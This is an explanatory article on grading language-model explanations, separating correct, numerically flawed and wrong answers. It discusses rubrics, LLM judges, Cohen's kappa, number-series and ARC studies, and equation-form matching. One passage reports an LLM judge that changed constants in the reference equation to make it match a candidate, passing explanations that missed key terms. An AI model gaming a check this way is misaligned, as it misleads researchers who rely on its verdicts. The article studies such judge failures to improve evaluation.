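# Grading explanations written by language models: separating fully correct, numerically flawed and wrong answers

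## What is graded and what the three verdicts mean

People often ask large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text, to explain things as well as to answer questions. A researcher may ask for the rule behind a run of numbers, a student may ask how to solve a word problem, and a lender may ask what a model looks at when it sorts loan applications. The model's *explanation* is free text that states a rule, a solution method or the basis of its own decisions. A grader compares it with a *reference*, which is the rule, solution or measured behaviour that the explanation should describe.

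Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, used about the simplest version of this grading. They showed five models the first five terms of 724 integer series and asked for the regularity in one sentence. They thought the resulting 3,620 sentences were too many for people to grade consistently, so they gave each one to OpenAI's o3 (itself one of the five models), along with the rule that had generated the series. For 1, 9, 17, 25, 33, Llama 3.3 wrote that each term adds 8 to the previous one, starting from 1. That explanation is clearly correct, and all five models got every plain arithmetic series right. Partly right explanations are harder to classify because o3 had only one option for an incorrect explanation, whatever the size of the mistake.

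### The explanation, the answer and the hidden reasoning

Suppose a model is given 7, 10, 13, 16 and asked for the next number and the reason for it. It may first generate private reasoning, usually called a chain of thought, and then reply with "19, because each term is 3 more than the one before." The final answer is 19, and the explanation is the part after "because". *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) represents the whole output as a reasoning trace R, enclosed between two markers, followed by an answer A. An explanation meant for a reader comes after the closing marker, in the visible text.

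Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested thirty-eight models on sixty graduate-level economics problems. When the prompt requested an explanation, each response received four separate marks: whether the final answer was correct, whether the response contained an explanation, whether the reasoning matched the reference solution, and whether the answer followed from the reasoning shown, which Akimitsu calls coherence. The grader saw only visible text. GPT-5.5 often spent several hundred tokens (pieces of words) on hidden reasoning and then returned only a word or number, and Akimitsu counted those replies as containing no explanation. That seems right, since readers can't use text they can't see.

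The grade does not cover whether the written text reflects how the model got its answer. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) points out that a model may not actually use the intermediate text it writes, even when writing it improves the model's predictions. So "each term is 3 more than the one before" can correctly describe the series even if the model found 19 another way.

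A response can earn different marks for its answer, its reasoning and its coherence, so a grade for the answer is a poor substitute for a grade for the explanation. "19, because each term adds 4" has the right answer but the wrong step, and it is incoherent because 16 plus 4 is 20. "20, because each term adds 4" is coherent but has the wrong answer. When Akimitsu asked for explanations on the unaltered problems, 62% of responses had the right final answer, 58% had reasoning that matched the reference, and 86% were coherent, so many responses were coherent but had the wrong answer. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found the opposite failure, flawed reasoning behind a correct answer, in 50 to 69% of the correct answers from three small models. That range depends on the cut-off for "flawed", and larger models may well do better.

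### Pattern, parameters and the three verdicts

The series 7, 10, 13, 16 follows the rule 3n + 4, where n is a term's position: the first term is 3 × 1 + 4 = 7, the second 3 × 2 + 4 = 10. Four explanations that a model might give for it:

| Explanation | Terms it produces | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 7 and add 3 | 7, 10, 13, 16 | fully correct |
| Start at 7 and add 4 | 7, 11, 15, 19 | numerically flawed |
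| Each term doubles | 7, 14, 28, 56 | wrong |
| It rises steadily | none in particular | true but incomplete |

The *pattern* is what an explanation claims about which quantities matter and how they are related. In this series, the pattern is that each term exceeds the one before by a constant amount. A *parameter* is a number that fills a place in the pattern, such as the starting value 7 or the step 3. An explanation is *fully correct* if its pattern and parameters both match the reference. It is *numerically flawed* if the pattern is right but at least one parameter or calculation is wrong. It is *wrong* if the pattern doesn't match, regardless of the numbers.

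An explanation that misdescribes the pattern is graded wrong even if it contains a correct number. When Ishikawa and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 the series 4, 20, 100, 500, 2500, its explanation was that the series multiplies by an increasing factor, starting with 5. The 5 is correct, but the factor never increases, so the explanation is wrong.

A parameter also has to be in the right place. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) describes a system that shows a model's explanation to plant operators only if it passes several checks. One check requires every number in the explanation to equal, after rounding, some number in the recorded facts of the incident. As the paper acknowledges, this shows that a number occurs in the facts, but not that the explanation uses it in its proper role. Similarly, "Start at 3 and add 7" has the right pattern and the same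 two numbers as the fully correct explanation, but both parameters are wrong, so it produces 3, 10, 17, 24.

An explanation such as "It rises steadily" doesn't fit neatly into any of the three verdicts. It states nothing false, but nobody could continue the series from it. Ishikawa and colleagues accept any description that doesn't contradict the given values, even one that couldn't reproduce them. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) compares the rules that models propose for number triples with the true rules, and its grader must reject any rule broader or narrower than the true one. The same vague sentence could pass in one study and fail in the other, and so could a rule that fits all the numbers shown but isn't the intended one. It seems safer to label such an explanation "true but incomplete" until the grader has chosen a policy.

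The same verdicts apply to solution methods. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shrestha, Kim and Ross, 2025) uses as one starting point a word problem in which Judy teaches 5 dance classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday. Each class has 15 students, who pay $15 each, so her weekly income is (5 × 5 + 8) × 15 × 15 = $7,425. A solution that sets out those steps but miscalculates the result as $7,245 is numerically flawed. A solution that leaves out Saturday and gets $5,625 is wrong, even though its arithmetic is correct.

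Shrestha and colleagues sort responses in nearly the same way, into correct answers, non-logical errors (bad arithmetic or a miscopied number) and logical errors (everything else, such as a missing step or a misused operator). A response with both kinds of error counts as a logical error, just as a wrong pattern takes precedence over a wrong number in the three verdicts. Their middle category is narrower because it covers only slips in carrying out a solution, while a numerically flawed explanation may also contain a number that the model got wrong from the start, like the step of 4. Wrong numbers and wrong patterns are also sometimes hard to tell apart. For example, "start at 7 and add −3" has the right form but describes a series that falls.

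### Why the difference matters

Changing one number fixes only one of the two failed explanations of the series 7, 10, 13, and so on. The tenth term is 34. Adding 4 each time gives 43, but changing the 4 to a 3 corrects that term and every other. Doubling each time gives 3,584, and no other multiplier would work because the ratio between neighbouring terms keeps shrinking (10/7 is about 1.43, 13/10 is 1.3), so the whole explanation has to be replaced.

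A wrong explanation also leads people to investigate the wrong thing. Suppose a lender's model explains its refusals as due to low income. If income does drive the refusals and only the stated cut-off is wrong, the lender can measure the cut-off and correct the explanation. But if postcode drives them, the lender will spend its time checking irrelevant income data.

That argument for treating a numerical flaw as the milder failure holds only when somebody notices the flaw. A reader without the reference sees a sensible structure with a definite number in it, and may act on the number. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, audited the 55 clinical calculators behind a widely used medical test for language models and found that one converted fentanyl patches to their morphine equivalent with a factor of 0.13, where current US guidance gives 2.4. The formula,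 dose times factor, is right, but for a patch that delivers 25 micrograms an hour, the correct factor gives 60 milligrams of morphine a day and the wrong one gives about 3. A clinician who believed the lower figure would think that a patient on a substantial opioid dose had barely had any. The vague advice to "convert the patch with the published factor" would do less damage, because the reader would have to look the factor up.

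Unit errors, too, can put a badly wrong value into a correct formula. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, list among models' typical errors in medical calculations the use of 134 micromoles per litre as if it were 134 milligrams per decilitre. For creatinine, the usual marker of kidney function, the correct conversion is about 1.5 milligrams per decilitre, so the value used is nearly ninety times too large. Other numerical flaws hardly matter. Krohn-Grimberghe's audit also found a pneumonia score, CURB-65, that added a point for blood urea nitrogen above 19 milligrams per decilitre instead of above 20, which changes the result only for patients between the two thresholds.

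The verdicts identify the kind of error, but how much harm an error does depends on how the answer is used. The verdicts are also reliable only if the reference answer is correct. The faulty fentanyl factor was in the benchmark's own code, and Krohn-Grimberghe found that several of the code errors had carried over into the reference answers, so a model could lose marks for a correct answer.

### Rubrics, judges and agreement

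A *rubric* is a set of written criteria that a grader uses to assign a verdict or points. For the running series, a rubric could first check whether the explanation describes a constant difference between terms. If it doesn't, the verdict is "wrong". If it does, the rubric could then check whether the series described starts at 7 and has a step of 3. The verdict is "fully correct" if both numbers match and "numerically flawed" otherwise.

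The grader may be a person or a *judge*, which is a language model prompted with the rubric, the reference and the explanation. The rubric limits what a judge can report. Under the rubric in *Failing to Falsify*, the judge must ignore differences of wording and reply with a single yes or no, so it would reply no to both "add 4" and "each term doubles".

A judge's overall agreement rate doesn't distinguish minor mistakes from serious ones. Before their main experiment, Ishikawa and colleagues graded 21 descriptions themselves and had five candidate judges grade the same ones. The best, o3, matched them on 17 (81%). In three of the four disagreements, it only confused two kinds of acceptable description. In the other, it rejected a description that the researchers had accepted.

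A *confusion matrix* brings it out. It is a table that counts, for each true verdict, how often the grader gave each possible verdict. Here is an invented one, in which a judge grades 100 explanations whose true verdicts an expert has already settled:

| True verdict | Judge: fully correct | Judge: numerically flawed | Judge: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
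| Numerically flawed | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong | 1 | 3 | 16 | 20 |

The diagonal shows the agreements, which total 57 + 8 + 16 = 81 out of 100. The middle row is worrying because the judge recognised only 8 of the 20 numerically flawed explanations and passed 10 as fully correct.

Some agreement comes free. A lazy judge that called all 100 explanations fully correct would agree with the expert 60 times. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes it as the proportion of agreement that remains after removing chance agreement, and gives the formula

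κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

In an example from Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, two obstetricians each classify the same 20 fetal heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17 (6 abnormal and 11 normal), so Po is 0.85. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. If each had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have said "abnormal" in 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% of cases and "normal" in 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5%, so Pe is 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. Vanbelle and colleagues find this easier to interpret in terms of disagreement: the obstetricians disagree about 31% as often as they would by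 chance.

The lazy judge gets a kappa of exactly 0. For the judge in the invented table, Pe is 0.60 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.13 + 0.20 × 0.19 = 0.472, and kappa is 0.64. That is a respectable kappa even though the judge misses most numerical flaws, so kappa should be reported with the confusion matrix.

Akimitsu had a second judge regrade a sample of responses for whether the final answer was correct. On the 2,634 where both judges gave a verdict, they agreed 97.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.95. This doesn't prove that either judge was right, because both could make the same mistakes. What they graded also matters, because it is usually easier to settle whether a final answer is correct than whether an explanation has the right pattern and the right numbers.

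## When an explanation counts as fully correct

Two graders can disagree about whether an explanation is right without either making a mistake, because "right" can mean that it fits the data shown, that it also predicts new cases, or that it states the rule the task's author had in mind.

### Three standards

Two rules fit the series 1, 2, 4. Either each term is double the last, or the amount added grows by 1 each time. The first rule gives 8 and 16 as the next terms, and the second gives 7 and 11. If an explanation only has to fit the data, both are fully correct. If it must also predict new cases, the next term shows which one is correct. If it must state the rule the series' author had in mind, a model that happened to choose the other rule loses the mark through bad luck.

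More terms make a coincidence less likely but can't rule it out. Straight lines between points on a circle divide it into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. The maximum seems to double with each added point, but for six points it is 31. Any five numbers also fit some polynomial of degree four or lower, so every five-term series has an exact formula.

Whether a series is ambiguous therefore depends on which rules the grader allows. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023) allows 197 functions, built from templates with constants between 0 and 4. A series counts as unambiguous if these functions give it only one valid continuation. The dataset has 140 unambiguous series and 57 ambiguous ones. Adding functions to the list could make some unambiguous series ambiguous, but could not do the reverse.

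In other tasks, dozens of explanations may fit the observations. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles for which a program can list them all. One shows stacks of blocks from above, and the model must propose a structure in which no block floats. If three squares are occupied and a stack may be up to three blocks high, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 structures produce the same view. A grader with only one of them as the reference would reject the other 26. Chen and colleagues instead count any proposal that fits the observations as valid. On real genetic data, they found more than 100 valid hypotheses.

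Asking a model repeatedly is a poor way to discover such rivals. If its K most likely explanations have a combined probability of α, then N independent samples contain, on average, at most K + N(1 − α) different valid explanations. With K = 5 and α = 99%, a hundred samples yield at most six on average. The models that Chen and colleagues tested tended to repeat themselves. As the list of valid explanations grew, the models' rate of valid proposals often stayed high, but the share of the list they covered fell.

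Fitting the data is also too easy a standard, since a model can meet it by repeating the data. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, gave models an incomplete classification of invented creatures and some observations to explain. In a real-world equivalent, a model would be told that Amy, Sally and Polly are cats and that all three are cute, and the hidden rule would be that all cats are cute. Hypotheses are weakly correct if they explain every observation and strongly correct if they exactly match the hidden rules. Models sometimes offered hypotheses that only restated an observation, as "Amy is cute" would in this example.

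With one hidden rule and the simplest classification, all the models scored above 80% on both weak and strong accuracy. With several hidden rules and a four-level classification, they all still reached at least 20% weak accuracy, but their strong accuracy was extremely low. Reasoning models such as o3 and GPT-5.4 did better on both measures, but a gap between the two remained.

Sun and Saparov also score how economical a set of hypotheses is. They take the average number of times each hypothesis helps to explain an observation and divide it by the same average for the hidden rules. In their example, three hidden rules help nine times in total, an average of 3. A model that writes "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" instead of "all rodents are mammals", and makes similar splits elsewhere, might need five hypotheses that help ten times in total, an average of 2, so its score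 would be 2/3, or 0.67. This is a fair way to give partial credit in these puzzles because the hidden rules are also the simplest ones. In other tasks, the author's rule may not be the simplest that fits.

By default, an explanation should probably count as fully correct if it gives the same results as the reference on every case the question covers, including new ones, however the model words it. For 5, 14, 29, 50, 77, "the gaps grow by 6 each time" (starting from a gap of 9) and "three times the square of the position, plus two" give the same terms at every position. Ishikawa and colleagues labelled the formula as correct but different from the generating rule when they tested candidate judges on this series. All five judges labelled it as matching the rule, which seems right.

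### What a judge accepts in a number series

The number-series study by Ishikawa and colleagues mostly applied the first standard, fitting the data. The judge labeled each of the 3,620 explanations as correct and as intended, correct but different, incorrect, or a statement that the series is random. The first two labels always counted as successes. "Random" also counted, except on the arithmetic, geometric and difference series, which have a plain rule.

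| Type of series | Example | Average success | Average success when the prompt allowed "random" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Geometric | 3, −6, 12, −24, 48 | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| Difference (gaps grow steadily) | 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Arithmetic, one term off by 1 | 8, 10, 10, 11, 12 | 41.7% | 53.8% |
| Geometric, one term off by 1 | 3, −6, 11, −24, 48 | 34.1% | 44.7% |
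| Difference, one term off by 1 | 4, 8, 11, 16, 22 | 41.8% | 51.8% |
| Random but rising | 17, 25, 33, 43, 50 | 35.4% | 56.4% |
| Random | 54, 1, 78, 7, 49 | 26.8% | 78.0% |
| All series | | 56.9% | 71.3% |

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. On difference series, GPT-4.1 had a success rate of 36%, while the other four models each reached at least 93%. For 9, 14, 23, 36, 53, GPT-4.1 generated an explanation that the series adds consecutive primes, although one of the differences is 9, which isn't prime. Over all series, success rates ranged from 33.0% for GPT-4.1 to 73.1% for o3. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to how current models perform, but the grading problems still apply.

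For the random series 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3 described two interleaved progressions, one falling by 27 (86, 59, 32) and the other rising by 24 (24, 48). Every number fits, so the explanation was a success. Under this explanation the next term would be 72, but the generator draws whole numbers from 1 to 99, so it would produce 72 about once in 99 attempts.

Series with one altered term are harder to grade. In 4, 13, 22, 32, 40, the intended rule is to add 9, and the fourth term is one too high. o4-mini explained the series as gaps that repeat in the order 9, 9, 10, 8. This fits all five terms, and the researchers accepted it as correct but different. Both rules give 49 and 58 as the next two terms, so a grader who checked only the next term would miss the difference. The rules first differ at the eighth term, where the repeating gaps give 68 and the intended rule gives 67.

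o3's explanation of the same series was simply to add 9. The researchers marked it incorrect, because 32 should then have been 31. But it is closer to the intended rule than o4-mini's cycle is. When the data contain an error, an explanation can fail to fit them and still have the underlying pattern right, so the three standards aren't steps on a single ladder.

The researchers also accepted an explanation from Gemini 2.5 Flash that described the series as adding amounts from a repeating four-step cycle, without naming the amounts. Five terms have only four gaps between them, so this description is true of any five numbers.

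### Counting "it is random" as a success

The original prompt asked for the regularity in the series, which presupposes that there is one. A second version let the models answer "random" if they found no significant regularity. Average success on random series rose from 26.8% to 78.0%, almost entirely because "random" answers rose from 12.8% to 75.8%. Other successful explanations fell from 14.0% to 2.2%.

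"Random" is the right answer for a random series but not for a series with one altered term, because most of the terms follow a simple rule that the explanation has missed. On difference series with an altered term, success rose from 41.8% to 51.8% when the prompt allowed "random". But the 51.8% includes the 19.6% of answers that were "random", so successful descriptions of a pattern fell to 32.2%.

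Recalculating the overall rates from the published ones shows how much depends on this choice:

| When "random" counts as a success | Original prompt | Prompt allowing "random" |
|---|---|---|
| On random series and those with an altered term (the study's rule) | 57% | 71% |
| Only on the two random types | 57% | 66% |
| Never | 54% | 51% |

The second prompt looks like a large improvement under the study's rule and a slight setback if "random" never counts. The middle row seems fairest because it credits "random" only where the reference is random. Even there, an answer that says only "random" omits the fact that some of the series rise.

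"The series is random" also differs from "I can't find a rule," because it is a claim about the series and can be false even when a model has found no rule. The second prompt blurred this distinction by offering "random" as the answer for a model that found no regularity. Some models could probably have reported more often that they had found no rule, since o3, acting as judge, accepted only 52 of its own 100 explanations of random series under the original prompt.

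### Rules that fit some or all of the examples

GPT-4.1 explained the random series 5, 8, 14, 24, 31 as alternately adding 3 and 6, which works only for the first three terms. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, measured how common such rules are, using puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation that the solver must infer and apply to a new grid.

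For each wrong answer, LeGris and colleagues gave a language model a short program that solves the puzzle correctly and asked it to edit a few lines so that the program would produce that wrong answer. They ran each edited program and kept it only if it did produce that answer. Then they ran the remaining programs on the example pairs to see how much of that evidence each program's rule explained.

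A *partial-match rule* reproduces some of the examples but not all. In one puzzle, the solver must colour the least common shape red and every other shape blue. A frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red, which works on the first two examples but fails on the third. An *alternative rule* reproduces every example but gives a different answer on the test grid. Researchers who grade written rules on ConceptARC, a related set of puzzles, label rules "correct-unintended" if they work but aren't the intended ones.

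Among the human errors that the programs could reproduce, 20.9% matched partial-match rules and 1.7% matched alternative rules. LeGris and colleagues compared models on 56 puzzles that people and every model setting had got wrong at least once. The shares were 20.2% and 3.0% for GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort, and 40.0% and 6.7% for Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model they tested. Qwen3.5-27B made fewer errors, but a larger share of them agreed with at least part of the evidence, which makes those errors harder for a grader to spot.

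These shares describe reconstructed rules, because nobody asked the solvers to write theirs down. The method reproduced only about half of the human errors and often found more than one program for the same answer. It also replaced program lines without adding any, so it probably undercounts rules more elaborate than the correct one.

Unless the data contain a known error, as in the altered series, a partial-match rule is wrong because it contradicts examples the solver could have checked. An alternative rule is also wrong by the definition used here, since its pattern doesn't match the reference, but the question is at fault. LeGris and colleagues call such rules arguably equally valid. The best remedy is to add an example that distinguishes the alternative rule from the reference, or to tell the model which kinds of rule to consider. If neither is possible, it seems fairer to report alternative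 rules separately than to count them with the other wrong explanations.

### Incomplete, contradictory, irrelevant and empty explanations

Teachers were grading such cases long before language models existed. *Towards Effective Tutorial Feedback for Explanation Questions* (Dzikovska, Nielsen and Brew, 2012) proposed five labels for students' short written answers to science questions. *SemEval-2013 Task 7* (Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues, 2013) based a public competition on them, using two datasets. Beetle has about 3,000 answers on basic electricity, and SciEntsBank has about 10,000 answers from 15 areas of science. Researchers still use both datasets. The table applies the labels to the series 7, 10, 13, 16, gives each label's share of the training data, and suggests which of the three verdicts it fits.

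| Label | Example | Beetle | SciEntsBank | Suggested verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Start at 7 and add 3 | 42% | 40% | fully correct |
| Partially correct, incomplete | The gaps are all equal | 23% | 27% | incomplete (own label) |
| Contradictory | Start at 7 and add 4; each term doubles | 27% | 10% | numerically flawed or wrong |
| Irrelevant | 7 and 13 are prime | 3% | 22% | wrong |
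| Non-domain | I don't know | 5% | 0.5% | no explanation (own label) |

The competition's organisers removed questions that had several unrelated correct answers, which avoided some of the difficulty of grading alternative answers. This is reasonable when a dataset has more questions than it needs, but it gives graders no practice on the hard cases.

The label "contradictory" is too broad for grading rules. In SciEntsBank, annotators divided each reference answer into small pieces, each roughly two key terms and the relation between them, such as a part of a plant containing seeds. They labeled a whole answer contradictory if it contradicted even one piece, however many others it got right. Beetle's annotators originally separated partly correct answers with some errors from completely incorrect ones, but Dzikovska and colleagues merged both into "contradictory" when they reconciled the two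 datasets. As a result, the merged label doesn't show how many answers needed only a small correction.

Incomplete explanations, like "It rises steadily", need their own label because they call for a different remedy from wrong ones. Dzikovska and colleagues separated the labels because a tutor would tell a student with an incomplete answer to fill in what is missing, but tell a student with a wrong answer to change it. The competition's three-label version lost this distinction by combining incomplete, irrelevant and non-domain answers as "incorrect". In the SciEntsBank training data, more than half of the answers in that combined group were incomplete.

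Not every omission makes an explanation incomplete. One ARC puzzle requires the solver to copy a grid four times, giving each copy a further quarter-turn. A rule that leaves out the turns still produces a definite grid, but the wrong one. The solution that left out Judy's Saturday classes also gives a definite but wrong result. A useful test is whether the explanation gives a result that contradicts the reference. If it does, it is wrong, or numerically flawed if only a number is at fault. An explanation is incomplete if it leaves the result open.

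Some omissions don't matter. One question in the competition asked how a girl could tell which of two minerals, one brown and one black, is harder. The reference answer was that the harder one will scratch the other, followed by a sentence applying this to the black mineral. A student who wrote just the first part left out only what a reader could work out.

How a study treats incomplete answers can change its headline figure considerably. In *Climate Finance Bench*, Mankour, Chafai and colleagues (2025) had people grade 330 model answers about companies' climate reports as correct (53%), incomplete (19%) or incorrect (28%). Counting incomplete answers as acceptable would raise the success rate from 53% to 72%. The incomplete label is also hard to apply consistently. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the same answers, it marked 66 as incomplete and the human graders marked 63, but they agreed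 on only 24. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) also found that model graders tend to choose the incomplete label for hard answers. Requiring graders to name what is missing can help prevent them from marking an answer incomplete just because they are unsure.

Irrelevant explanations belong under "wrong". The statement "7 and 13 are prime" is true, but as an answer to "what is the rule?" it gives the wrong pattern, and fixing it means replacing it. Model scores in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (Zhao and Li, 2026) weakly support this classification. On a scale from 0 to 4, irrelevant answers averaged 1.57, much nearer to contradictory answers (1.27) than to incomplete ones (2.48). The support is weak because the scoring criteria themselves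 penalised missing concepts and faulty relations.

An empty reply, or "I don't know", contains no pattern to compare with the reference, so it should count as no explanation. Grading it as wrong would treat admitting ignorance the same as confidently stating something false. It should still be included in the total used to calculate the success rate, because otherwise a model could improve its rate by explaining only the easy cases.

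## Telling the pattern from the number

Assigning the three verdicts requires separating a pattern from the numbers in it. The most exact way to do this comes from equation discovery, where researchers use programs, and lately language models, to find formulas that describe data. They often test a method on data from a known formula, so they need to tell whether the formula it finds has the right form even if some constants are wrong.

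### Comparing formulas without their constants

Suppose the reference is 2x + 5, and an explanation says to add 1 to x, double the result and add 5. Comparing the explanation with the reference takes four steps.

1. Write both rules in the same standard form by multiplying out brackets and collecting like terms. The explanation, 2(x + 1) + 5, becomes 2x + 7.
2. Replace each fitted constant (a number that someone could adjust to make the formula match data) with a placeholder. Both rules become ax + b.
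3. Compare the terms. Each rule has one term in x and one constant term, so the patterns match.
4. Put the numbers back and compare them. The 2s agree, but the 7 should be a 5, so the explanation is numerically flawed.

An explanation that gives 2x² + 5 fails at step 3. It becomes ax² + b, and no values of a and b make that equal to 2x + 5 for every x. The verdict is "wrong", even though both constants match the reference. Trying a few values could mislead a grader, because 2x² + 5 gives the right result when x is 0 or 1, while 2x + 7, where only the constant is wrong, never does.

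The order of the steps matters because a grader who put in placeholders before multiplying out would get a(x + b) + c for the first explanation and might take it for a different pattern. But the standard form can also hide a relation between the numbers. Both (x + 3)², which multiplies out to x² + 6x + 9, and x² + 6x + 10 become ax² + bx + c, but only the first is the square of a linear expression. If it matters that the rule is a square, the grader has to add the condition b² = 4ac to the pattern.

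*LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly this procedure for differential equations, which describe how fast quantities change. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.6, receives both equations with their constants included, plus each variable's range of values. It needs the range because some rewritings hold only for some values. For example, log(xy) equals log x + log y when x and y are positive, but not when both are negative. The judge puts both equations in standard form, replaces the coefficients but keeps the exponents, and matches the terms one to one. Matching exponents may differ by up to 0.005. The patterns don't match if the functions differ or if either equation has a term that the other lacks, even a constant.

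One of Abhyankar and colleagues' test equations gives the acceleration of a falling object as 9.81 − 0.0021175v², where v is its speed. Under these rules, an answer with 0.003 in place of 0.0021175 has the right form, but an answer with v in place of v² doesn't. Many of the test systems have two or three equations, and they score each equation separately, so a method that recovers two out of three gets 0.67. The judge agreed with a manual review on 98.4% of the comparisons assessed.

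Abhyankar and colleagues adapted the idea from Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, a set of 239 equation-discovery problems designed so that models can't solve them by reciting textbook formulas. Shojaee and colleagues strip out comments, replace the constants with placeholders, and have GPT-4o reason about the two formulas before it decides whether they are equivalent. They call the share of equivalent answers symbolic accuracy. Two of the researchers checked 130 of the problems and agreed with GPT-4o on 123 (94.6%). *SURFACEBENCH* (2025) uses the same preparation and judge for formulas that describe surfaces.

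Shojaee and colleagues score a formula's predictions separately from its form. Later results show that this is useful, because a formula can predict accurately and still have the wrong form. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, Saveliev, Holt and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods on the benchmark's 128 synthetic problems. On the materials science problems, their own method met the benchmark's threshold for accurate predictions in 93% of runs but never recovered the reference formula's form. It tended to approximate the true terms with combinations of other terms.

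A yes-or-no check on form also doesn't show how close a wrong formula came. Hua, Li and colleagues (*Finetuning Large Language Model as an Effective Symbolic Regressor*, 2025) therefore remove the coefficients, compare the two formulas on six features, including operators, functions and variables, and average the similarities. This helps in training a model, since a nearly correct formula earns some reward. It is less useful for assigning a verdict, because 2x² + 5 shares most of its features with 2x + 5 but is still wrong if 2x + 5 is the correct answer. Hua and colleagues also give a separate reward for an exact match.

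### When the judge changes the wrong formula

"Same form" can mean several things. A strict grader matches terms one to one. A looser one accepts an explanation if some choice of its constants would turn it into the reference. A third test comes from ERBench, a benchmark that Mathevon, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026), in *On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery*, describe in their survey of ways to evaluate discovered equations. It uses computer algebra to check whether the difference between two formulas is a constant, or their ratio a nonzero constant. Applied by hand to the reference 2x + 5, the three tests give different results:

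| Explanation | Terms match one to one | Some constants would make it match | Difference or ratio is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + 7 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3x + 5 | yes | yes | no |
| 2x | no | no | yes |
| 0.001x² + 2x + 5 | no | yes, if 0.001 may become 0 | no |
| 2x² + 5 | no | no | no |

Only the first column fits the three verdicts. The algebra test rejects 3x + 5, which has just one wrong number, and accepts 2x, which leaves out a term.

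Another weakness of the middle column is that it works only if the judge adjusts the explanation and leaves the reference alone. Saveliev and colleagues read their judge's logs and found that it commonly changed constants in the reference instead, for instance to 0, so that terms disappeared and the two equations matched. Given a reference of 3x² + 2x + 5 and an explanation of 2x + 5, such a judge would set the 3 to 0 and pass the explanation, even though it missed the most important term.

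Saveliev and colleagues added a line to the prompt telling the judge that the reference is always correct and that "you should not consider altering its constants/parameters". They don't report how often the judge had altered the reference or how well the new line worked. The wording of the original question may have been partly responsible. Mathevon and colleagues paraphrase it as whether any constant values would make the reference equivalent to the hypothesis, which a judge could easily take as permission to change the reference. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) paraphrases it the other way round, as whether any values would make the hypothesis match.

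Even with the added line, a judge can still delete surplus terms from the explanation by setting their constants to 0. Mathevon and colleagues give an example with the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which has three terms, each with the coefficient −1. Their second candidate equation has the same three terms with coefficients of −0.89, −0.9 and −0.85, plus two extra terms with coefficients of 0.0004 and −0.0008. A language model replied that no constant values would make the two equations equivalent. Taken literally, that is false, because they become equivalent if the first three coefficients are set to −1 and the other two to 0. The model's verdict still matches what comparing terms would give, since only three of the five terms appear in both equations. The prompt should say that no constant may become 0, so that the judge reaches this verdict reliably.

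The high agreement rates don't rule out such mistakes. In the comparison by Saveliev and colleagues, no method recovered the right form in more than 6% of runs. If that figure is accurate, a judge that always answered "not equivalent" would have been right at least 94% of the time. An agreement rate of 95% or 98% is much stronger evidence of a reliable judge if the sample contained many true matches.

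*SR-Scientist* (2025) has its judge grade each pair ten times, and people decide any case in which the votes differ. In a preliminary study of 121 cases, the judge matched the human verdict in 98.3% of those with unanimous votes. Repeated grading exposes inconsistent verdicts, but it can't detect a misreading that the judge makes every time.

### Numbers that may belong to the pattern

Placeholders work well for 2x + 5 and 2x + 7 because 5 and 7 are clearly adjustable constants. Other numbers are harder to classify. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) screens pairs of mathematical statements with a strict judge. The judge's prompt lists a flipped sign, a changed exponent, an altered modulus and a different bound as differences that make similar-looking statements not equivalent. That standard is right for deciding whether two statements mean the same thing, but it doesn't help separate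 numerical flaws from wrong patterns, because 2x + 7 isn't equivalent to 2x + 5 either.

A wrong exponent could count as an error in the pattern or in a number. Doubling x multiplies x² by 4 and x³ by 8, so the exponent determines how the result grows, which is a strong reason to count it as part of the pattern. But some exponents come from measurement. In *LLM-ACES*, a test equation that models language death contains the exponent 1.2. An answer with 1.25 expresses the same idea with a slightly wrong measurement, yet the judge must reject it because it is off by more than 0.005. The case for calling the constant a number is stronger still when the variable is in the exponent. For example, 2ˣ and 3ˣ are roughly e^(0.69x) and e^(1.10x), so they differ only in a coefficient.

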